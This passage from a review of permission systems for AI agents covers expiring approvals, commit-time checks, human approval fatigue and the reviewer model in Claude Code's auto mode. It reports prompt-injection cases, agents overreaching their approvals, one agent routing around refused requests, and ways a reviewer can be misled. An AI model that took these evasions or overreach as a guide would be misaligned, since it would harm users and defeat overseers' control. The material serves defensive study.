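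In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, swapped a tool or skipped a condition. Of the legitimate tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, so users would otherwise have faced many prompts about intermediate amounts they had not specified. But every participating service has to run a language model that translates tasks correctly, and the user's instruction has to be unambiguous, such as "Pay a quarter of my balance". "Tidy up my reports folder" has hundreds of acceptable outcomes, so no server could work out from it which forty files the agent should move.

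*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that keeps approvals but limits what each one covers. It describes every tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effect the call has. When the user approves a call, Conleash offers a few boundaries of different widths, such as this file only or everything in the folder above it. Later calls that fit inside the chosen boundary in all four respects run without a prompt, and a call that exceeds it in any respect triggers a new one. A user who lets the agent search the sales folder will therefore be asked again if the agent tries to search the whole home directory with the same tool.

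Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their count, 291 of the calls went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash detected 278 of these, while a standing permission for the tool or its server detected none. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls crossed one. But a standing permission would do poorly under any definition, because it checks only the tool's name.

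| System | What it attaches an approval to | What happens outside the approval | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | One file and effect, for one stage of a task | Refusal, unless the contract allows a new grant | Nothing from the closed grant |
| Progent | A policy for the current request | The policy blocks the call or applies a fallback | General rules that someone wrote for every task |
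| PAuth | The exact operations the task implies, including amounts and recipients | The user decides | Nothing |
| Conleash | A boundary of source, destination, sensitivity and effect | The user decides and may widen the boundary | The approved boundary |

Conleash can narrow an old approval but cannot make it expire, because it has no way to express a time limit such as "allow for today". It also relies on a language model to classify each call. Classification took 4.69 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the rule check. An agent that moved 300 reports, each in a separate call, would wait about 23 minutes for classifications unless the system could reuse earlier ones, as the researchers suggest.

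### Checking again just before the effect

Expiry removes permissions whose purpose has ended, but it helps less when a permission becomes wrong while the agent is still using it. For example, an agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a change, and then make the change without checking the approval again.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a change permanent checks the authority for it at that moment. In his example, an agent prepares to release software, and the owner then withdraws the only approval. The software hasn't changed, so it passes a check that it is still the right version, and an ordinary service publishes it.

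Under commit-time authorisation, the service makes a change only if a single approval meets five conditions: nobody has withdrawn it; the facts it relied on, such as a document's version, still hold; any required earlier steps are complete; it specifies that exact change, including the target and contents; and the route by which the request arrived, such as a particular branch of the workflow, is still valid.

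All five conditions have to hold for the same approval, because a service that combined facts about different approvals could act without permission. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for that version, then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is the current version. A service that checked those two facts separately would make the change, although no live approval covers a change to version 8.

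To find out whether such failures occur in real products, Santos-Grueiro reviewed security advisories that makers of agent products had published after fixing faults. Seventeen met criteria he had set before reading them, 13 from OpenClaw and two each from Cursor and Claude Code. In five of the 17, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after it was approved, and in another case it carried out a queued action after the owner had tightened the policy.

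In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, the prompt displayed a command but left out some of its arguments, or an approval for one folder let a command run in a different one. Expiry would not have helped, because the permission was wrong from the start. Seventeen fixed faults, mostly from one product, can't show how common either kind is, but they are a reason not to treat stale approvals as the whole problem.

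Another approach is to tell the agent to check its own authority. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on local services, in which an owner withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows in how many of 36 trials each model completed the task without authority.

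| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |

Some of the failures in the first column were unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 trials the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools would have shown it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of them. The notices worked well with the stronger models, but Qwen often sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

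A check in the service works even if the agent doesn't notice that its permission has been withdrawn. In a separate test with OpenHands, a coding agent, three strong models fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. All 12 attempts succeeded without the check, and none succeeded with it. In 11 of the 12 trials with the check, the agent instead published to a test environment, which the release instructions allowed. The check added less than a thousandth of a second on average to an operation that took about 50 thousandths.

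Approvals can be enforced only if every change passes through a service that checks them. A company can build this check into its release system or ticket database. But when an agent deletes a local file through the shell, the operating system checks only whether the account may delete the file, not whether the deletion was approved.

Expiry is more complicated when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a single-use pass for the exact change, and the second consumes it as it acts. If the pass lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the second service can use the pass at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a five-second pass and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the change could still go through up to 5.2 seconds after issue, even if the approval had since been withdrawn.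 The pass is therefore still a brief standing permission, but it is far safer than one that lasts until someone deletes it.

### What expiry costs

Standing permission is meant to spare people prompts, but the prompts return if permission ends with the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tying approvals to the task stopped the reuse of old ones in their tests because it stopped all reuse between tasks, including legitimate reuse that users had wanted.

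Suppose a person gives an agent ten tasks a day, and each needs the same six kinds of command that require approval. With standing permission, the person answers six prompts in total. If approvals end with each task, the person answers 60 prompts a day, or about 1,200 in a month of 20 working days. Approving every action separately would require far more prompts, since a single task can contain hundreds of actions.

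Expiry can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In additional tests of PORTICO on real software projects, the agent completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version that never revoked permissions completed all 42. In the failed runs, the contract closed a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, or the model did not ask again. On another set of tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permissions. This second gap reflects all of PORTICO's restrictions, not just the closing of permissions. Success on those tasks fell to 21% when the agent's access was fixed at the start and never extended.

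If a permission expires too early, the user can see that the task is unfinished, grant the missing permission and try again. For many jobs, that is better than an old permission letting through a wrong action, which the user may not notice until the damage is done. But somebody has to write the contract that says when each permission ends, and it seems unlikely that anyone would do so before asking an agent to tidy a folder. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long writing a contract takes or whether two people would write the same one.

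PAuth avoids the extra prompts by treating the instruction as the approval, which works only for instructions precise enough to check. Conleash avoids some of them by applying an approval to later calls within the same boundary. In a study with 16 participants, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a prompt because they fell inside a boundary the user had already approved. Participants also chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. People seem more willing to give standing permission when they can see its limits, but this is safer only if they choose reasonably tight boundaries.

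Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The group is small and consisted mostly of frequent agent users, but their answers suggest a practical limit on how often approvals can expire. If approvals expire so often that the prompts become a nuisance, people will look for the broadest permission available, and the agent will end up with more standing authority than before.

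## Approval of each action by a person

When a permission expires, a person is prompted to approve the next action it would have covered, so the protection depends on how well that person judges the request. In experiments, people caught between 5% and 76% of harmful actions, depending on who the reviewers were, what the prompt showed and how many prompts they had already answered.

### What a prompt leaves out

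To judge a request, a person needs to know what the action will do on this machine, whether the task calls for it, how it builds on earlier steps, and whether anyone can undo it. The prompt usually shows the command or a short description of it.

Suppose an agent tidying the Reports folder finds some scanned PDFs that it cannot read. It downloads a free text-recognition program and asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine because many Python programs have used a file of that name for installation. But the command runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. The script could upload the user's saved logins while installing the program, and the person would see the same prompt as for a harmless installer. To tell the difference, the person would have to read the script and every other file it loads or downloads.

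Showing more of the code doesn't always help the user judge an action. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word, and searched the file for the old and new words. Someone who doesn't write shell scripts could not tell that this was harmless. The prompt also included an option to allow `sed -i` without further approval, and that command can edit any file the account can write to.

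A request that seems harmless on its own can also cause harm because of the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to fill `report.csv` with individual invoice entries, and the agent then requests permission to send the auditor that file. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the permission prompt shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

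To measure how much the missing information matters, the researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
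| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, because only 20 people used each design. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With either design, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had only a dozen requests to review and no other work to do.

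### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic tested people under conditions closer to a programmer's working day. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and published the results in August 2026 when it announced its new default mode. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command had no harmful effect.

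The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone, and missed 110.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people answer many prompts. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the testers who saw the dangerous command late were chosen at random. If people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the drop partly reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

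Testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains less of the result than the decline might suggest. Halving the number of prompts would probably not have made them good reviewers. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have seen the prompts as an obstacle to their coding.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% if one request in 200 deserved refusal. It is more worrying alongside the 13.6%, which suggests that people would have given many of those approvals whatever the prompt contained.

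Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They probably do, but a plan also contains many choices to disagree with, and users may reject one simply to ask for a change. The rejection rate therefore does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

The rate for people at work could well differ from 13.6%. The testers had no stake in the code, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was measuring its own product and published the result while making that product the default. It reported how many dangerous commands auto mode stopped in this test but not how many harmless ones, and a reviewer that refused every command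 would have scored 100% on the reported measure.

Evidence from code review also suggests that attention declines, in this case over months instead of a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from coding agents in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while they commented on the code 22% less often. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone.

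Better code from the agents could produce the same pattern, including the fall in comments, because reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Reviewing a pull request also differs from answering a permission prompt, because the code is already written and the reviewer can spend hours on it.

### Everyday actions and standing rules

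People who aren't programmers will also supervise agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Americans who did not work in software each supervise an assistant through a simulated day. After exclusions, 113 participants remained.

The assistant took 18 actions while sorting an inbox, getting its user to the airport and finishing some travel plans. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach. It called the airport to confirm a flight, added $12 of travel insurance, bought a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleted an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, read private messages, and posted publicly that the user was travelling.

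Participants used one of three designs. With per-action approval, they allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. With automated review, a model had already let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. With standing rules, participants first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

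| Result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, per-action approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than standing rules (interval 3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs. Standing rules led to fewer prompts than per-action approval, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

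The rules did so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. There were 245 chances to overreach across the 35 participants. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "automatically" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 produced a prompt. Participants approved 133 of those prompts and refused 66. In total, 148 overreach actions ran under standing rules, and a person had approved 133 of them just beforehand.

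Participants who wrote standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Part of the gap arose because anyone firmly opposed to an action could choose "never" and would not be asked about it again, which left more willing participants to answer. This does not explain why standing rules did worse overall, since the total includes everything that "never" rules blocked. People who had just written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

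Participants also approved some actions they had opposed when asked about similar ones before the simulated day. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" about an overreach action later received a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The clearest missed chance to block overreach was the permission to read private information. No task needed it, so a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with any task, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so that feeling was a poor indicator of what they had stopped.

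Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the first round of recruitment, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 people from the first round, standing rules still blocked 25 points less than per-action approval, but only 16 of those people had used standing rules. The four categories were also broad. For example, a rule about deletion covered both a duplicate itinerary and a work record. People might commit more readily to narrower rules.

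A more basic limit is that Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it. With per-action approval, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport, and most were presumably glad to have the flight confirmed. Without that call, the share of overreach they refused rises from 60% to 68%. Approving travel insurance that nobody asked for is also a much smaller mistake than approving the upload of a password file.

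### Why the two experiments rank people and models differently

The model did far better than people in Anthropic's test. In Yan's test, per-action approval by people did about six points better than automated review, but that gap could be due to chance. The model had a different role in each test, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

Anthropic's model could block a command by itself. Yan's could only allow an action or pass it to the participant, who often said yes. Yan's model was also good at detecting overreach, since it passed on all seven overreach actions. The 54% therefore measures how people responded after the model had allowed some harmless actions without asking them. If the model had blocked every action it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions: booking the airport ride, binning a promotional email and deleting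 a duplicate itinerary.

People stopped 60% of the unwanted actions in one experiment and 13.6% in the other, and the larger question is why. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers are a useful third group to compare.

| Experiment | What people judged | How common the bad requests were | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command during coding work | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest prompt | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
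| Yan, per-action approval | A plain description of an everyday action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | A statement of what the action would complete | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The number of prompts explains part of the difference. Yan's participants answered at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on, so something else must have mattered more.

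Wording is a likely reason for the difference. Anyone can judge a request such as "Read your recent bank transactions", but people first have to work out what a shell command does. The participants also had different tasks. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", while Anthropic's testers had coding to do and each prompt interrupted it.

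The type of action also matters. The overreach in Yan's study involved money, messages and personal records, on which people without technical training have firm views. It was also common, so someone who had just refused a lounge pass had reason to look closely at the next request. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and nothing had prepared them for it. Hossain and colleagues' simplest prompt was brief and left out important facts, yet people refused 45% of the unsafe requests. This suggests the frequency of bad requests, or the fact that people had nothing else to do, may matter as much as the wording.

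Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. In real use, as in Anthropic's test, harmful requests are rare and the person is usually busy. For shell commands in a long session, Anthropic's figure is probably the better estimate, even if people take more care with their own files. For an occasional, plainly worded request to spend money or send a message, people may do nearly as well as Yan's participants.

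### How practitioners say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, late 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). Many said they look at one detail, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

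People check riskier requests more carefully. About 77% do so when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. Nearly everyone is more willing to allow reading than other actions. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or administrator rights (56%), but only 23% said the same about deletion. People also consider whether they could undo an action. One interviewee, who was cautious about deletion requests, relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes.

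This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if the prompt shows which requests are risky. A person who looks for deletions and unfamiliar files would see neither in `python3 setup.py`. Familiarity also weakens the habit. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said they "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) compared how 203 developers review an agent's code with how they approve its actions. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code were almost as likely to often approve at least one type of action without close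 review (61%). Their code review would miss a command that uploads a password, because the command leaves no trace in the code.

Awareness of the risks did not go with more careful review. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This matters because heavier users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to examine their requests less.

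Both surveys rely on self-reports, and the practitioners who say they read carefully may overestimate how closely they do. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can also be reasonable. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast, and this may have removed some honest answers along with the careless ones.

Even a careful refusal may not achieve what the person intended. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the user could not tell whether the alternative was legitimate. "Deny" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any means", and a prompt with one refusal button does not distinguish them. A user who wants to protect a password file has to rule out the whole approach, for example by telling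 the agent not to attempt anything that needs the password.

People may also see fewer prompts than their settings lead them to expect. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June. They found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting guaranteed a prompt every time.

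### Approving plans and consequences

If people are poor at judging commands, one remedy is to ask them to approve a plan, which they can understand more easily. The plan describes the work before the agent starts, and one decision can cover many actions. For the Reports folder, the agent might propose to sort the files by year, list the twelve that appear to be duplicates, and ask whether to delete them. A user who wants to keep every draft can then object without having to spot a deletion among three hundred moves.

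Reviewing a plan also helps with the problems developers notice most often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 51% because it has changed more than they requested, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky command. A misunderstood task is easier to see in a plan than in any single command.

But people can approve plans by habit too. In interviews with ten software practitioners for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six described skimming or rushing through plans, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, partly because they expected to check the result later. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

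The researchers then built a tool that breaks a plan into parts and lets the developer challenge its assumptions, edit each part or add tests that the result must pass. In a comparison with the planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers using the tool raised more points about how the software should behave and how to verify it. They also felt more in control but took longer. The comparison did not test whether they would catch a dangerous step.

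Approving a plan also has two problems that a better layout cannot fix. A plan might include "install a text-recognition program", which looks as harmless as `python3 setup.py`, and the user cannot tell from either what the script will do. Agents also often depart from their plans, according to an analysis of 16,991 runs that Felder and colleagues cite. Unless the harness blocks actions outside the plan, the agent can still take actions the user did not approve.

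Checking at intervals during the work would catch some departures. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment from *When Should Users Check?* (2025), in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. People's sense of control in Yan's experiment is a reason not to treat these preferences as evidence of safety.

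A prompt can supply the missing information by describing an action's consequences instead of showing the command. For example, the user might read that the next step will delete twelve reports, four of which have no other copy. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, and Wu and colleagues recommend previewing which files it will change. The software has to work out those consequences first. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose missed seven of 120 violations in a separate test and was inconclusive on six more. It also relied on a complete record of what the agent had done, and if a script ran where the harness could not observe it, the script's actions would be missing from that record.

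A confident but mistaken summary could be worse than a bare command, because it gives people a reason to stop looking. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that an interface showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

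Better prompts also take longer to answer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed 33 seconds for a statement of combined effects. At that rate, approving three hundred separate file moves would take about two and three-quarter hours. Approving one plan for the moves and then judging the deletion of each of the twelve suspected duplicates would take less than seven minutes, plus the time to read the plan.

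## Approval of each action by a model

A model can judge a well-explained request in a few seconds, while a person needs about half a minute. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, while the model's block rate stayed flat. Claude Code's auto mode uses these advantages by having a second model, the reviewer, make most of the decisions that would otherwise fall to the user.

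### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for customers on the Team plan. It was meant for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks. Anthropic opened it to all users in July, and from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Enterprise customers still had to choose it.

That exception ended on 28 September, according to Anthropic's changelog. As of December 2026, new sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and with every cloud provider, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. A company that has made no decision about auto mode therefore already has it if its developers run a recent version. Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health records. Unattended runs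 also start in Manual mode. They briefly started in auto mode with some providers, but Anthropic reversed that change in October.

In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before doing the same for their organisations. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

### What reaches the reviewer

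The harness applies the user's rules first. It then allows reading and most edits inside the working folder without review. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, go to the reviewer.

In the Reports folder, a shell command that moves a draft would go to the reviewer, whose default rules permit ordinary file operations there. The reviewer should block a command that permanently deletes old reports, because the default rules forbid destroying files that existed before the session unless the user asked for it. But the agent can rewrite a report with its built-in editing tool without review. Anthropic exempts such edits because programmers can check them afterwards in version control. A folder of office documents often has no version control, so a wrong figure in a rewritten table might go unchecked.

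Commands that match a narrow allow rule also skip the reviewer. If the user has permanently allowed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, it starts immediately. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still cover an option its author did not foresee, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, though those commands then have to wait for a decision.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's saved instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which keeps hostile text in a web page or PDF away from the reviewer. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

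Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also received the explanations and results, it did worse on a test set of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The chosen version also leaves out information the reviewer sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since had the harness collect some of the missing information. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the reviewer.

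The review has two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model flags an action, it gets the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

Some of the reviewer's rules are absolute, such as never approving sending secrets to an outside server, even if the user requests it. The user can override other rules with a specific request, so "force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite that branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not. Companies can add rules in ordinary prose and list the servers and storage they trust. But a developer's personal exception can override a company rule that isn't absolute, so Anthropic advises companies to use the harness's deny rules for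 anything that must never happen.

### After a refusal

A refusal goes back to the agent as the result of its tool call, usually with the name of the rule the call broke. The harness also tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the work instead of trying to get around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. Anthropic says that in this and two similar cases the agent either found a safer route or asked the user.

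After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts resume until the user approves a prompted action. In unattended runs, where nobody can answer a prompt, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic's documentation. The original version ended the run instead. If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, the harness refuses the action.

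The user can still decide some cases, through "ask" rules or by approving a blocked action from a list. If the user types "don't delete anything", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block deletions. But it reads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the protection can disappear when the harness shortens a long session, while a deny rule stays in force.

### The first error rates

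Anthropic published error rates with its description of the design in March 2026. The table shows how the second stage changed them.

| Test cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Ordinary action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreach actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

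The second stage reduces wrong blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent moving 300 reports one at a time would be wrongly blocked about once, and would usually have to retry. But the second stage also more than doubles the share of overreach that gets through.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might do better or worse on it.

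In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared systems, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history on the server. The reviewer identifies the overwrite as dangerous but accepts the user's request as permission, although it doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treats one earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

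The same error could easily occur in the Reports folder. "Tidy up" can sound like permission to delete duplicates, especially if the user approved deleting one an hour earlier. A stricter reviewer would avoid this mistake but would also interrupt work the user wanted. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Later tests

By August, Anthropic had studied sessions from ordinary use in May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

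This comparison is encouraging but does not show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would be smaller even if the same number of people suffered harm. Anthropic did not say how many sessions it graded.

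Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more facts about the user's environment. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement probably extends beyond the attacks Apollo shared. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal work.

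### One model with and without review

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks on one OpenAI model with two levels of permission. It used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026. It did not show Anthropic its 72 scenarios, and it ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

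| Model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, automated review | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Claude Code, bypassPermissions | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, successful attacks fell from 137 out of 720 with full access to 42 with automated review. The reviewing model may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewed mode also keeps Codex's sandbox, which full access removes. The test compares two complete sets of permissions, so it can't separate the effect of the review from that of the sandbox.

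The choice of model mattered more than the review. Anthropic's models followed fewer planted instructions with no permission checks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with a reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not tailored to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it while promoting auto mode. By then, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer, so the 5.83% may be out of date. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but 72 scenarios are too few to rule out that others would.

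### Judging what a command did

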